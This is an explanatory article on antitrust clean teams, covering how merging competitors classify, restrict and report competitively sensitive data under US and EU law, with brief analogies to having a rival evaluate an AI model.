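# Antitrust clean teams: how rival firms exchange competitively sensitive data, and what this suggests for evaluating a rival's AI model

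## Why rivals show each other secret data, and what the law forbids

A clean team is a small group of named people who may read a competitor's secret commercial data on behalf of a company that must not see the data itself. Companies mostly set up clean teams when considering a merger, takeover or joint venture with a competitor. The members are often outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with a few employees. None of them makes decisions about pricing, sales or strategy in the competing business, and they may report only filtered findings to the company they work for. An AI developer faces a roughly similar problem when it wants a rival to test its model without learning how the model works.

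Clean teams handle competitively sensitive information, which is non-public data, such as current prices, costs, customer terms and plans, that a rival could use to compete less or to copy. The disclosing party is the firm that the data belong to, and the receiving party is the firm on whose behalf the team reads them. The category is broad. In one telecoms takeover, the European Commission included tariffs, margins, the cost of running the network past each home, and the expiry dates of contracts with television suppliers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Gun Jumping in M&A* (2021), a law firm's memorandum on the case.

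### The buyer's problem

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy its closest competitor. The target's value depends on what its customers pay, how long their contracts run and what its goods cost to make, but published accounts reveal little of this. A year of rising revenue could come from a better product or from discounts that end in spring. A buyer that can't tell which will either overpay or lower its offer to cover the risk, so a seller with a sound business also has reason to share the details. But the two companies must keep competing for the same customers until the deal closes. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepted in March 2018 guidance that companies in this position typically have a legitimate need for detailed information about each other, both to negotiate the deal and to carry it out.

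A sale usually begins with first bids, when the seller shows summary figures to a fairly large number of possible buyers, some of them competitors. A few bidders go on to due diligence, the detailed investigation of a business before a buyer commits. The seller and the chosen buyer then sign, which binds them to the deal, but they remain separate businesses until it closes. If the deal is large enough, they must notify competition authorities and wait for the review to end before closing. Meanwhile, they plan how to combine the businesses after closing, which is called integration planning. Fewer people see the data as the process goes on, but what they see gets more detailed, and the most revealing material tends to reach the buyer late.

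The deal may then collapse. Alcon dropped its purchase of LENSAR, another maker of lasers for cataract surgery, in March 2026 after an FTC investigation. Edwards Lifesciences and the heart-device company JenaValve gave up their merger after a federal judge blocked it in January, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). By then, each would-be buyer presumably knew a lot about the other company, and each remained a separate business with an interest in beating that company.

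### Two dangers

Exchanging secret data creates a danger of coordination, because competition depends partly on each firm not knowing what the other will do next. Suppose two suppliers bid for a contract, and one offers 92 because it doesn't know how low its rival will go. If it had read in the rival's files that the rival never goes below 100, it could have offered 99 and still won. The customer would pay 7 more, even though the suppliers had agreed on nothing. The danger is greater when both firms have read each other's files, because each can then keep its price high with some confidence that the other will do the same.

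While reviewing a merger between two firms in the hair transplant business, the FTC found that their chief executives had repeatedly told each other about future products, price floors, discounting and expansion plans. The agency allowed the merger but brought a charge over the conversations, which it thought had reduced each firm's uncertainty about its rival and served no legitimate business purpose.

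Another danger is that the receiving party uses the data against the company that disclosed it. A company that has read a rival's contracts can offer the rival's best customers slightly better terms, or it can copy a process or product plan. Customers may gain from this for a while, so a competition authority has less reason to object. The injured firm must rely mainly on its confidentiality contract and the law on trade secret misappropriation (acquiring, using or disclosing another's protected secret without the right to do so). The two dangers overlap, because a target that loses its main customers to the buyer before closing will be a weaker competitor if the deal then fails, which also hurts customers.

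Coordination and misuse are still worth distinguishing, because the disclosing party's consent resolves only the concern about misuse. If two chief executives willingly swap price plans, neither has a complaint against the other, but their customers can end up paying higher prices. The two concerns also apply to different readers. Coordination is a risk when the information reaches anyone who influences prices, bids or commercial plans. Misuse is a risk when it reaches anyone who could use it, which can include an engineer with no role in pricing.

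### Which rules cover an exchange and which cover early control

Two kinds of competition rule in the US and the EU apply to these exchanges. One covers dealings between competitors that lessen competition, whether or not they plan to merge. The other protects merger review by prohibiting gun-jumping, which means taking control of a target, or acting as one firm with it, before the law allows the merger to take effect.

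| Rule | Exchange of data alone | Early control | Applies until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 (US) | Yes, if it unreasonably harms competition | Yes, if the parties' coordination does so | Closing |
| FTC Act, section 5 (US) | Yes, as an unfair method of competition | Yes, on the same ground | Closing |
| Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (US) | Only as part of a shift of control | Yes | End of the waiting period |
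| Treaty, Article 101 (EU) | Yes | Yes, if the parties coordinate | Closing |
| Merger Regulation, Article 4(1) (EU) | Only as part of a shift of control | Yes | Notification |
| Merger Regulation, Article 7(1) (EU) | Only as part of a shift of control | Yes | Approval, or expiry of the review deadline |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they usually judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any legitimate benefit. Jones Day's *FTC Warns Parties on Information Exchanges During M&A Due Diligence*, a law firm's note on the 2018 guidance, points out that section 1 applies during due diligence before signing, during integration planning, and between the end of merger review and closing. Regulatory clearance therefore does not by itself let the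 firms share data freely.

How little it takes to break section 1 of the Sherman Act is disputed. The US Department of Justice (DOJ), which enforces the Act, has argued that sharing information can violate it without any agreement on prices, even where the firms see only aggregated data (totals or averages). It repeated much of this argument in early 2026 in two private lawsuits, over turkey and frozen potato products, in which buyers say that producers exchanged data through a benchmarking service. The DOJ took no position on who should win either case. Its arguments also concern continuing exchanges between producers with no merger in prospect. A one-off investigation for a real purchase is much easier to justify, but a company would still be unwise to assume that averaging the numbers makes an exchange lawful.

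Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition, gives the FTC a similar power, and the FTC used it in the hair transplant case. It also used Section 5 against two makers of welded aluminium tubes. That case is closer to a clean team's usual work because the exchange took place during due diligence. The data included customers' current and future prices, and the FTC reasoned that the harm could have lasted longer if the deal had fallen through.

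The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires parties to a deal above a certain size to notify both agencies and then wait before closing. Steptoe's *Below the Threshold, Not Above the Law* puts the threshold at $133.9 million in 2026 and the wait at 30 days, which the agencies can extend. If the buyer takes control during the wait, the agencies can seek penalties without proving any harm to competition. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* lists the current maximum as over $53,000 for each day of the violation.

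In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay about $5.6 million, the largest US penalty for gun-jumping. One of them, Verdun, had agreed in July 2021 to buy another, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty*, EP let Verdun and the third company, XCL, which was under the same management as Verdun, take over much of its daily decision-making before the waiting period had run, and EP's planned drilling stopped. The case also involved access to competitively sensitive information, according to A&O Shearman's *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty*. The FTC staff wrote in 2018 that gun-jumping may include an exchange of sensitive information but typically also involves actual coordination of the two businesses. Gun-jumping cases are uncommon. In *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and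 Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026), the law firm Skadden counts three complaints over breaches of the HSR Act in fiscal 2025, including failures to file.

The European rules are divided in much the same way. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices, including exchanges of information, and it too applies until the deal is completed. Article 4(1) of the EU Merger Regulation requires a company to notify the Commission of a large deal before putting it into effect, and Article 7(1) forbids the company to put the deal into effect, even partly, before the Commission approves it. A buyer that notifies on time but puts the deal into effect before approval breaks only Article 7(1), while one that does so before notifying breaks both articles, and the Commission can fine it for each.

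Under both articles, the test is whether the buyer's conduct contributes to a lasting change of control, and particularly whether it can exercise "decisive influence" over the target. An exchange of data can count as evidence of that influence, as it did against the telecoms group Altice. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the EU's General Court accepted in its Altice judgment that showing a buyer sensitive data can be a normal part of an acquisition, if the exchange is properly conducted and directly related to the buyer's need to value the business.

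### When an exchange alone breaks the law: the Portuguese banks

The clearest recent European precedent on information exchange is a Portuguese banking case that did not involve a merger. In September 2019 the Portuguese Competition Authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging data every month between 2002 and 2013. The data covered current and planned credit spreads (roughly, the margin between what a bank charges a borrower and what it pays for its own funds), the risk factors behind those spreads, and how much each bank had lent in the previous month. The authority treated the exchange itself as a restriction of competition "by object", a category for conduct so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove any effect on the market. It did not allege that the banks had fixed prices or divided up customers. The banks argued that an exchange alone could not fall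 into that category, and the Portuguese court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

On 29 July 2024, in Case C-298/22, the Court of Justice ruled that an exchange of information between competitors can by itself restrict competition. Each company must decide its policy independently and stay uncertain about what its competitors will do next, and an exchange that removes this uncertainty is a form of coordination. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), gives two conditions. The information must be confidential, meaning that companies active in the market do not already know it, and strategic, meaning that it can reveal, perhaps only when combined with other known facts, how a competitor intends to act on something the firms compete over.

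The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its summary of the judgment that information about current or past events is also strategic if a participant can infer from it, precisely enough, what another will do. An authority does not have to show that coordination between the banks was the only possible result of the exchange.

A buyer's investigation of a target is quite different from the Portuguese exchange, which was mutual, monthly and more than ten years long, in a concentrated market that new banks found hard to enter. The "by object" category is also narrow. As Cuatrecasas' *Judgment of the CJEU in the Portuguese "Banking Case"* (2024) explains, an authority must look at the content, context and aims of the exchange, and find no economically rational explanation for it other than an anticompetitive one. A real purchase provides another explanation, but only for the data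 that the purchase requires. Future price plans sent to a sales director are hard to explain as part of valuing the target. An exchange that falls outside the "by object" category can still be unlawful because of its effects.

The banks never paid the fines. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national judges, and the Portuguese competition court upheld the fines in September 2024, according to the news agency Lusa (2025). In February 2025 an appeal court in Lisbon held by a majority that the case had run out of time. The conduct had ended in March 2013 and the limit was ten and a half years. According to the court's press note, the Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa's *Nota à Imprensa* (2025), the limit expired in September 2023, or February 2024 at the latest, before the Court of Justice ruled. The competition authority's challenge in the Constitutional Court failed,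 according to DLA Piper's *Main developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* (2026). The Court of Justice's interpretation of Article 101 still binds other national courts that face a similar question.

### The FTC staff guidance of 2018

American practice on clean teams relies heavily on a blog post that FTC staff published in March 2018 about exchanging information before mergers. Much of it is practical advice on clean teams, masking, reports and the destruction of documents. The staff call the advice "suggestions" and add that the list is not exhaustive, that other safeguards may work as well, and that whether any of them works depends on the facts of the case. The post is not a regulation. It does not bind the courts or the commissioners, and a company that follows all of it gets no immunity. It does indicate what FTC investigators expect to find when they review a merger, and the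 staff warn that a breach of the parties' own protocol may lead to a separate investigation.

The post was still on the FTC's website in April 2026, but the two agencies had withdrawn their better-known joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors, issued in 2000, as out of date in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Comments closed on 24 April, and the revision was still under way in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new text should cover. Businesses want the agencies to explain, among other things, how far anonymisation, aggregation and restricted access reduce the legal risk of an exchange, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ and FTC Consider New Framework for Competitor Partnerships* (2026).

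## Sorting the data and choosing who may see them

Before a buyer and seller that compete exchange any files, they must decide which data only a clean team may read and who should be on that team. The two decisions depend on each other because the people who can most safely see the most sensitive data often can't make much sense of it.

### Three tiers of data

The seller's managers and lawyers do most of the sorting. The managers know which figures matter in their industry, as the South African law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr notes in *Keeping it clean*, and the buyer can hardly sort documents it isn't allowed to read. Each item goes into one of three tiers. The buyer's whole deal team may read open data, only the clean team may read clean team data, and nobody on the buyer's side sees withheld data before closing.

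| | Open | Clean team only | Withheld until closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Regional or global totals, older results | Current revenue by customer or product | Live bids too small to affect the valuation |
| Prices and costs | Published price lists | Customers' current prices, discounts and margins | Future price plans that the valuation doesn't need |
| Products | Products already on sale | Research and launch plans that support the price | Formulas and designs that the buyer can value without reading |
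| Staff | Headcount by department, health and pension plans | Detailed pay data | Performance records of individuals |

Lawyers largely agree on the boundary between open and clean team data. The US law firm Wilson Sonsini, in a client note of September 2024, treats regional totals, historical figures and benefits plans as low risk, and current prices, production capacity, customer lists and product plans as high risk. A longer list comes from Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026), which the British testing company made with the private equity firm EQT before a possible takeover. It also covers lost bids, supply contracts and projects still under negotiation. (Companies in British public takeovers post such agreements on their websites, which is why real examples are easy to find.)

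These lists cover withheld data less fully, because what is withheld depends on what the buyer needs. Under the Intertek agreement, each side discloses clean team data only as far as the deal reasonably requires, and either side may withhold anything for any reason. Some items, such as individual performance records, could move into the clean team tier if the buyer showed a good reason to see them.

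Pending bids are the hardest data to classify. The Department of Justice wrote in 2003 that competitors should not, as a general rule, obtain each other's future prices for particular customers before closing. But in its 2002 case against the software company Computer Associates, it had accepted that a buyer may need to know about contracts in the pipeline to value a business. The law firm Kramer Levin cites both statements, which are compatible if the 2002 statement is an exception to the 2003 rule. The Computer Associates settlement let the company see a target's pending bids only if they were material to understanding the target's future earnings. That would cover a tender worth half of next year's revenue but not a routine quote to a small customer.

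Pay data are competitively sensitive too, because companies also compete for workers. A firm that knows what its rival pays engineers can offer its own engineers less. The buyer may still need some salaries if it wants to negotiate new contracts with the target's senior managers, and such an exchange is unlikely to break the law, according to an American Bar Association handbook quoted by Kramer Levin. A manager who sets wages should not see the other firm's pay data, even if she has nothing to do with product prices.

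### How to tell which tier an item belongs in

Firms can share public information freely. Who may see the rest depends mainly on how old and detailed the figures are, how few firms compete in the market, and whether the question at hand requires them. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) also lists the stage of the deal as a factor.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, recommends in its *Guidelines for the Analysis of Previous Consummation of Merger Transactions* that a clean team show executives sensitive data only as totals or as figures at least three months old. Three months is probably long enough for petrol prices, which change daily, but it is far too short where customers sign three-year contracts, because last spring's price still applies. Under the Portuguese banks case, even past figures count as strategic if a rival can infer future conduct from them. Some companies' contracts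 allow for this. Atlas Holdings' *Clean Team Agreement* (2025) with the banknote printer De La Rue covers "recent, current or proposed" prices, costs and sales volumes, so a figure doesn't become open just because the quarter has ended.

Data are detailed if they point to particular customers, suppliers or factories. Totals hide this detail, but they protect less when they cover few competitors. If a trade association reports regional sales of 50 million and only two firms sell there, the firm that sold 30 million knows that its rival sold 20 million. Similarly, blacking out a customer's name in a contract does not hide who it is if the contract mentions the town where that customer has its only factory. Staff at the FTC therefore advise more care with redaction when a market has only a few well-known firms and some of them are bidding. They also suggest checking whether bidders could work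 out redacted information by combining documents, including schedules that the seller adds to the data room later.

The need test is most useful when the buyer starts from a question rather than a list of documents. A buyer who wants to know what share of revenue comes up for renewal within a year needs only one percentage. A lawyer checking whether the largest customer can end its contract if the company is sold needs only one clause of that contract, and the seller can black out the price. A request for "all customer contracts" would expose far more and might not answer either question faster.

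Sorting takes time, and sellers under pressure make mistakes. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr describes a cautious alternative in which the clean team receives all the data, sensitive or not. This avoids the risk of putting a price list in the wrong folder, but the buyer's other staff have nothing to read until the team reports. The approach probably suits small or very hurried deals best.

### How disclosure changes as the deal proceeds

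The seller can release more sensitive tiers of data on the same subject as bidders drop out. Suppose bidders worry that the target depends on a few customers. At the first-bid stage, the seller might tell all eight bidders that its ten largest customers bring in 60% of revenue. In due diligence, the clean teams of the last two bidders might read the ten contracts with the names masked. The chosen bidder's clean team might learn the names shortly before signing, when the deal is likely enough to justify it. The FTC staff recommend this kind of progression, with clean team agreements used once a few serious bidders need detail.

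Early disclosure is riskier because the deal is less likely to happen at that stage. But companies often think about competition law late. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr warns that they may not consider it in detail until they draft the purchase agreement or the merger filing, when due diligence may be under way or finished.

In a British public takeover, a seller has another reason to share little at first. It must give any other genuine bidder that asks the same information it gave the first, even if that bidder is "less welcome", according to the 2015 version of *Practice Statement No 30* (2008) from the Takeover Panel, which supervises takeovers. If a bidder's lawyers need data for regulatory approval, the Panel normally lets the seller give the data only to that bidder's outside competition lawyers and economists. The seller then needs to give them only to the rival bidder's advisers of the same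 kind. If the data leak to the first bidder itself, the seller would normally have to give them directly to the rival too.

Lawyers disagree about whether a buyer can better justify seeing more data before signing or after it. Kramer Levin thinks the need grows as closing approaches, and that the limits can be relaxed once regulators have approved the deal and closing is imminent. A 2006 article that the firm cites takes a somewhat contrary view, because detailed data may be critical to the price before signing, and fewer people see them then, often people less involved in daily business. Integration planning brings in more of the managers who run the business. Kramer Levin is probably right about the buyer's need, but the article identifies a practical danger that a clean team's membership list, drawn up for due diligence, will grow without fresh checks. Some integration work avoids this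 problem because technical staff with no commercial role can do it. For example, they can prepare to merge the two companies' computer systems, even though those systems hold customers' prices.

### Outside advisers or employees

K&L Gates' *FTC Offers Advice on Avoiding Violations in Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018) describes two classic ways to staff the work. The buyer can use employees with no part in pricing, sales, customer selection or product development, or it can hire a consultant to analyse the data and give it only combined figures.

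| Reader | Expertise | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyers | Competition law and contracts, little knowledge of the trade | High fees, though they already work on the deal | Advice that reveals the data by accident |
| Economists and consultants | Markets, costs and valuation | High fees, and time to learn the business | Work for other competitors |
| Retired managers | The trade, though their knowledge dates | Moderate fees | Old loyalties, shares or new directorships |
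| Employees without a commercial role | The buyer's own business and plans | Time away from their jobs, and limits on the next one | Use of the data in a later job |

A team of outside lawyers is the strictest choice. The American adhesives company H.B. Fuller accepted one in June 2026 when it considered buying a British maker of surgical products. Under Advanced Medical Solutions' *Regulatory Clean Team Agreement* (2026), the two law firms named 13 lawyers and one economist, plus unnamed junior and support staff. Lawyers may have a duty to tell a client what they know, so H.B. Fuller had to give up its right to ask them for the data. The team could advise on whether regulators would approve the deal, but not on whether the business was worth the price. The Takeover Panel bars advisers working on the bid itself from such a team and wants membership kept to "an absolute minimum".

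To set a price, a buyer needs people who understand margins and markets. Wilson Sonsini mentions bankers and consulting firms that can study the data and give the buyer a high-level assessment. These outsiders bring methods that the buyer's own staff may lack, but they often specialise in an industry and may advise several firms in it, which creates a risk of leaks. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr considers outsiders ideal but accepts that time and cost often rule them out.

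Retired managers have much of an insider's judgement but no power to set prices. A former sales director, for example, can tell a normal discount from one offered in desperation. But a retired manager may still have commercial ties, so the seller should ask about shareholdings, consulting work and board seats. An agreement like Intertek's has no separate category for retired managers, so they would presumably join as outside advisers.

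Employees know what the buyer plans to do with the target, and they cost less. The Intertek agreement allows them on the clean team, as does Tinicum's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026), which covers a joint bid with Blackstone for the British engineering company Senior. But the buyers in both cases are investment firms, whose employees don't usually sell competing products. Any overlap is more likely to come from another company the firm controls. A manufacturer bidding for its closest rival will find it much harder to fill a team with employees who know the trade but don't work in it.

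CADE allows employees to join clean teams too, but advises that they request and receive information only from their own company. It also recommends that clean team work be their only job or their priority, which helps keep them out of meetings where the data would be useful.

### Vetting members and limiting their next jobs

Clean team membership depends on a person's job, but some rules exclude more jobs than others. In the oil companies' gun-jumping case, the Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025) keeps sensitive data from employees "directly responsible for the marketing, pricing, or sales" of a competing product. The FTC staff also exclude people responsible for competitive planning or strategy. The Intertek and Tinicum agreements go further and exclude research and development staff, which also guards against copying.

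Job titles don't reliably show who influences prices. A finance director who must approve every discount above 15% helps to set prices, and so does a lawyer who sits on the bid committee. Vetting should therefore cover the decisions a person approves and the meetings they attend. The worst person to give access to is someone who decides on bids. In 1999 Computer Associates placed a vice-president at the headquarters of Platinum, a rival it was buying, where he approved or rejected Platinum's larger discounts. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2002), Computer Associates saw customers' names, list prices and proposed discounts, and Platinum did not limit how Computer Associates used this information.

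People added later need the same checks, and the FTC staff advise outside lawyers to vet them too. Under the Intertek agreement, a party that wants to add an employee must give the person's name and job function and confirm that they meet the test. Deals move fast, so the other side is taken to agree if it doesn't answer within 12 hours. For a request made after 8pm, the 12 hours start at 8am the next day. The Tinicum agreement also requires consent but has no such deadline. For outside advisers, both agreements require only the name of the firm, so the seller may not know which consultants are reading its files. The Takeover Panel is stricter, and wants the names and roles of key individuals and a say over anyone who joins later.

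The remaining risk is that a member learns a rival's prices and moves to the sales department after the deal fails. Intertek and Tinicum both use a "cool-off period" of 12 months from the end of talks, during which members may not take commercial jobs in the areas where the companies compete. If someone leaves the team early, the period starts when they last had access to the data. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2024), which the British investment platform made with a group of private equity buyers, sets a minimum of six months and extends it for as long as the data could still affect competition. CADE lets employees return to their old work at once, provided they keep the data secret even from their own company. That is easier to accept if they have received only their own company's data, as CADE advises.

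A fixed period is easier to enforce, but the Hargreaves Lansdown formula matches the risk better because some data stay sensitive longer than others. Six months may be long enough for spot prices but too short for plans for a product due in two years. Ambitious employees will also hesitate to join a team that keeps them out of commercial work for a year or more.

### When the best judge is the riskiest reader

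Suppose a target's main asset is a new coating process. An economist can add up what the process has cost, but only a coatings chemist can judge whether it will work in a factory, and the buyer's best chemist runs the buyer's competing project. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr describes a general difficulty in choosing clean team members, who must be distant enough from strategy not to misuse the data but know the business well enough to assess them.

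One solution is for the chemist to write the questions without seeing the data. The Hargreaves Lansdown agreement lets the team take advice from the buyer's managers as long as it tells them nothing secret. The chemist could then write a list of tests for an outside specialist to carry out. This works well for the first round of questions. The second round is harder because good follow-up questions depend on the answers, and the team's own follow-up questions can reveal secret information. For example, if the specialist asks which of the buyer's plants can run at 140 degrees, the chemist learns something about the process.

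Another option is to divide the data among several teams, which the Intertek and Tinicum agreements allow. The chemist could study the process without seeing prices, while an accountant studied costs without seeing the formula. That reduces the danger of coordination but does little to prevent copying, since the chemist still sees the process, which is the part most worth copying. Hargreaves Lansdown's agreement deals with this by temporarily removing employees with commercial duties, including research, from decisions in the competing area. But the buyer then loses its best chemist for months, and he will still remember what he read when he returns.

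Kramer Levin accepts that a buyer's operational staff may need sensitive data to decide whether to go ahead, for instance when much of the price is for the target's technology. It advises giving them access as close to signing as practical, preferably in an oral presentation, and taking back any documents. The Intertek agreement similarly allows a person with a commercial role to see limited data in exceptional cases, if competition law permits it and both sides agree in writing. Buyers of new technology are more likely to need such an exception, because outsiders can work out margins and renewal dates from contracts without much knowledge of the trade but find new technology much harder to judge.

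Executives must approve a purchase on evidence that they can't read. CADE bars anyone from sitting on both the clean team and the committee of executives, who see only processed figures but may ask for more detail within agreed limits. Company boards often rely on auditors and engineers, but they can usually look at the underlying papers if they have doubts. With a clean team, they can't, although they can choose the questions and have a second adviser inside the team check the first one's work. A board that still isn't satisfied can lower its offer or walk away. Either would hurt the seller too, which gives the seller some reason to let in another expert.

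## Reporting findings without revealing the data

Many of the executives who read a clean team's report also approve their own company's prices, bids and wages, so the report has to help them value the target without helping them compete with it. Removing names and averaging figures hides much of the sensitive detail. But readers know their own company's figures, and sometimes they can use these to work out the figures behind an average with simple arithmetic.

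### From the clean room to the board

Suppose two makers of cardboard boxes plan to merge, and the buyer's board wants to know how much the merged company would save. The clean team compares what the two companies pay for paper, freight and energy, and what each plant spends to make a box. It does this analysis and keeps its working papers in the clean room, the part of the deal's document store that only team members can open.

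The target pays $640 a tonne for 50,000 tonnes of paper a year, while the buyer pays $610. At the buyer's price the target would save $30 a tonne, or $1.5 million a year. Reporting only the total saving could still reveal the target's price, because the buyer's managers know what their own company pays and can probably estimate the target's tonnage from its output. Dividing $1.5 million by 50,000 tonnes gives $30, so the target must be paying $640. A sales manager who worked this out would have a fair idea of how low the target could bid for a contract.

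The team can avoid this by adding the saving on paper to the savings on freight, energy and overlapping plants, and reporting only the total, as a range. The board can use a range of $9 million to $13 million in its valuation, but nobody can work out the price of paper from it.

| The board's question | What the clean team reads | What the board receives |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the merged company save? | Unit costs at each plant, suppliers' prices | $9 million to $13 million a year, most of it within two years |
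| Does the target depend on a few customers? | Sales and margins by named customer | The ten largest bring in 50% to 65% of revenue |
| Could revenue fall soon? | The expiry date of every contract | Between a quarter and a third of revenue comes up for renewal within a year |
| Did discounts produce last year's growth? | Discounts by customer and month | Discounts explain less than a fifth of it |

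When a report has to discuss individual customers, the team replaces their names with codes. Codes protect less if they stay the same from one report to the next. If Customer C has the highest margin in the March report and the earliest contract expiry in the April report, a reader can combine the two facts and may recognise the customer. New codes in each report prevent this, but then the board can't follow a customer across reports.

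The team then combines individual figures into totals, averages or ranges. A court may accept averages, as one did in the US case *Omnicare*, where two merging health insurers exchanged averaged prices. FTC staff also suggest that an independent agent could collect and aggregate the data before any bidder receives them. This protects the seller even if the clean team is careless, but the team then can't check whether one unusual contract distorts an average.

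FTC staff advise that counsel review any report before it goes to business staff. The reviewer should usually be an outside lawyer, because judging what a draft reveals requires seeing the data behind it. For each figure, the lawyer can ask whether the board needs it, what its readers already know, and whether it would help any of them set a price or a wage. The file also needs checking, because a chart pasted into a presentation can include the whole spreadsheet behind it. Lawyers are probably better at spotting names than at noticing figures that readers could use to calculate the confidential ones, so a member of the clean team should also try to recover the original figures from the draft, using only what the buyer's managers know.

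After approval, the report goes to a fixed list of readers, and counsel keeps a record of every figure released. The riskiest moment may be when a director asks a follow-up question at the board meeting and a team member answers from memory, because nobody has reviewed that answer. It's safer to reply later in writing, after the answer has been reviewed.

Some findings can't be aggregated without losing information the board needs. If one customer brings in a quarter of revenue and can leave when the company is sold, the board needs to know, but anyone in the industry may guess who the customer is. The buyer can sometimes protect itself through the contract, for example with a lower price if revenue falls by more than a set amount after closing, so that it needs to know less about the customer beforehand.

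### Four leaks

As with a trade association's regional sales, a total that covers only two companies lets each work out the other's figure. If the clean team reports that the merging companies sold 1,000 units between them, a buyer that sold 620 knows the target sold 380. An average reveals just as much if the buyer knows how many units it covers, because multiplying the two gives the total.

Adding more companies would help. If the 1,000 units came from three companies, the buyer would learn only that the other two sold 380 together. But a merger usually has just two parties, so the team has to report a range instead of the exact total. If it reports "between 900 and 1,200", the buyer can work out only that the target sold between 280 and 580. The team should choose its ranges before it calculates the total, because if it builds a range around the true figure, such as 900 to 1,100, anyone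 can find that figure by taking the midpoint. Ranges are a problem for people who need the exact number. A logistics manager can't easily plan a warehouse for somewhere between 900 and 1,200 units, so the detailed plan must wait until closing or go to someone on the clean team.

Two averages can together reveal what a single customer pays. Suppose the clean team reports in March that the target's ten customers pay an average of 50. In April the board asks how the business would look without its largest customer, and the team reports that the other nine pay an average of 49. All ten customers pay a total of 500 and the nine pay 441, so the largest pays 59. Statisticians call this differencing, and it is easy to miss because neither average reveals a customer's price by itself and different lawyers may have reviewed the two reports.

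The team can prevent this by comparing every new figure with all the earlier ones and refusing to report an average for a group that differs from an earlier group by only one or two customers. Rounding also helps. If the team rounds both averages to whole numbers, the reader's calculation multiplies the rounding errors by ten and by nine, so the largest customer's price could be anywhere between 49.5 and 68.5. With one decimal place, the range shrinks to between 58.05 and 59.95. But a buyer has good reason to ask how the target would do without its largest customer, and a strict rule prevents a direct answer. The team might instead say whether the business would still earn the return that the board requires.

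An average can also be very close to one customer's price. Suppose one customer buys 90% of the target's output at 100, and three small customers buy the rest at 120. The average price per unit is 102, within 2% of what the large customer pays. If each of the four bought 25%, the average would be 115 and would reveal little about any one customer's price. Capping the largest customer's share of the average therefore protects that customer, but here the team could meet a cap only by withholding the average or by weighting all four customers equally. Equal weighting would also give 115, and a director who multiplied that by the number of units sold would overstate revenue by about 13%.

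This problem is more basic in acquisitions, because all the target's figures come from one company. An average over 50 customers, or over many more, may hide what each one pays, but the buyer still learns how the target prices in general, which would be useful in every bid. A board can usually make do with a finding about profit, such as whether the target's margins are higher than the buyer's own, and leave the average price in the clean room.

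Short answers can leak as much as figures. Suppose a price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. If the team answers whether it is above 512, half of the possible values disappear, and each further question can halve what remains. Ten yes-or-no answers leave one value, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. Executives usually start with a much better guess. Someone who knows that a price lies between $80 and $120 needs at most six answers. This can happen without any plan, as a director asks whether the target is cheaper in Germany, then whether the gap is more than 5%, then whether it is more than 10%. (Pass-or-fail results from tests of an AI model can add up in the same way.)

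Counsel can limit the number of answers about any one figure. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would still leave 128 of the 1,024 possible values. But a limit isn't enough by itself, because a lucky question such as "Is it 317?" could reveal the figure immediately. Fixed bands are safer. If the team only tells the board whether a price is below $90, between $90 and $110, or above $110, repeated questions reveal only the band. However, the board can't get answers to more detailed follow-up questions, which are often the most useful ones.

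### The health-care safety zone

For almost three decades, US companies had official numbers for how much aggregation was enough, at least in health care. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) included a "safety zone" for surveys in which competing providers, such as hospitals, shared prices or wages. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge a written survey, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

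- A third party managed the survey, for example a trade association, a consultant or a university.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Recipients could not identify the prices or pay of any particular provider.

A survey outside the zone could still be legal. The agencies would weigh its likely harm against its benefits, though they thought exchanges of future prices were very likely to be anticompetitive. They also reviewed plans in advance. In February 1994, a wage survey proposed by the New Jersey Hospital Association won approval, according to *Health Care Business Review*. An independent third party would publish only aggregated figures, at least three months old, from which nobody could identify an individual hospital's answers.

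The minimum of five contributors prevents a hospital from finding one rival's figure by subtracting its own, and the 25% limit keeps any one hospital from dominating an average. Neither limit prevents differencing, which is working out one hospital's figure by comparing two averages. If six hospitals pay an average of 50 an hour and five of them pay an average of 49, the sixth pays 55, although both averages have enough contributors. Only the last condition on the list, which sets no numerical limit, would rule this out.

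The safety zone was never designed for clean teams, whose data are usually current and come from one or two companies. But lawyers in other industries used its numbers as a rule of thumb for benchmarking surveys. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, explaining that health care had changed a great deal and that the statements had become too permissive about information sharing. Doha Mekki, a senior department official, argued in a speech that month that modern algorithms can draw useful conclusions even from old, aggregated data. The FTC withdrew the statements in July.

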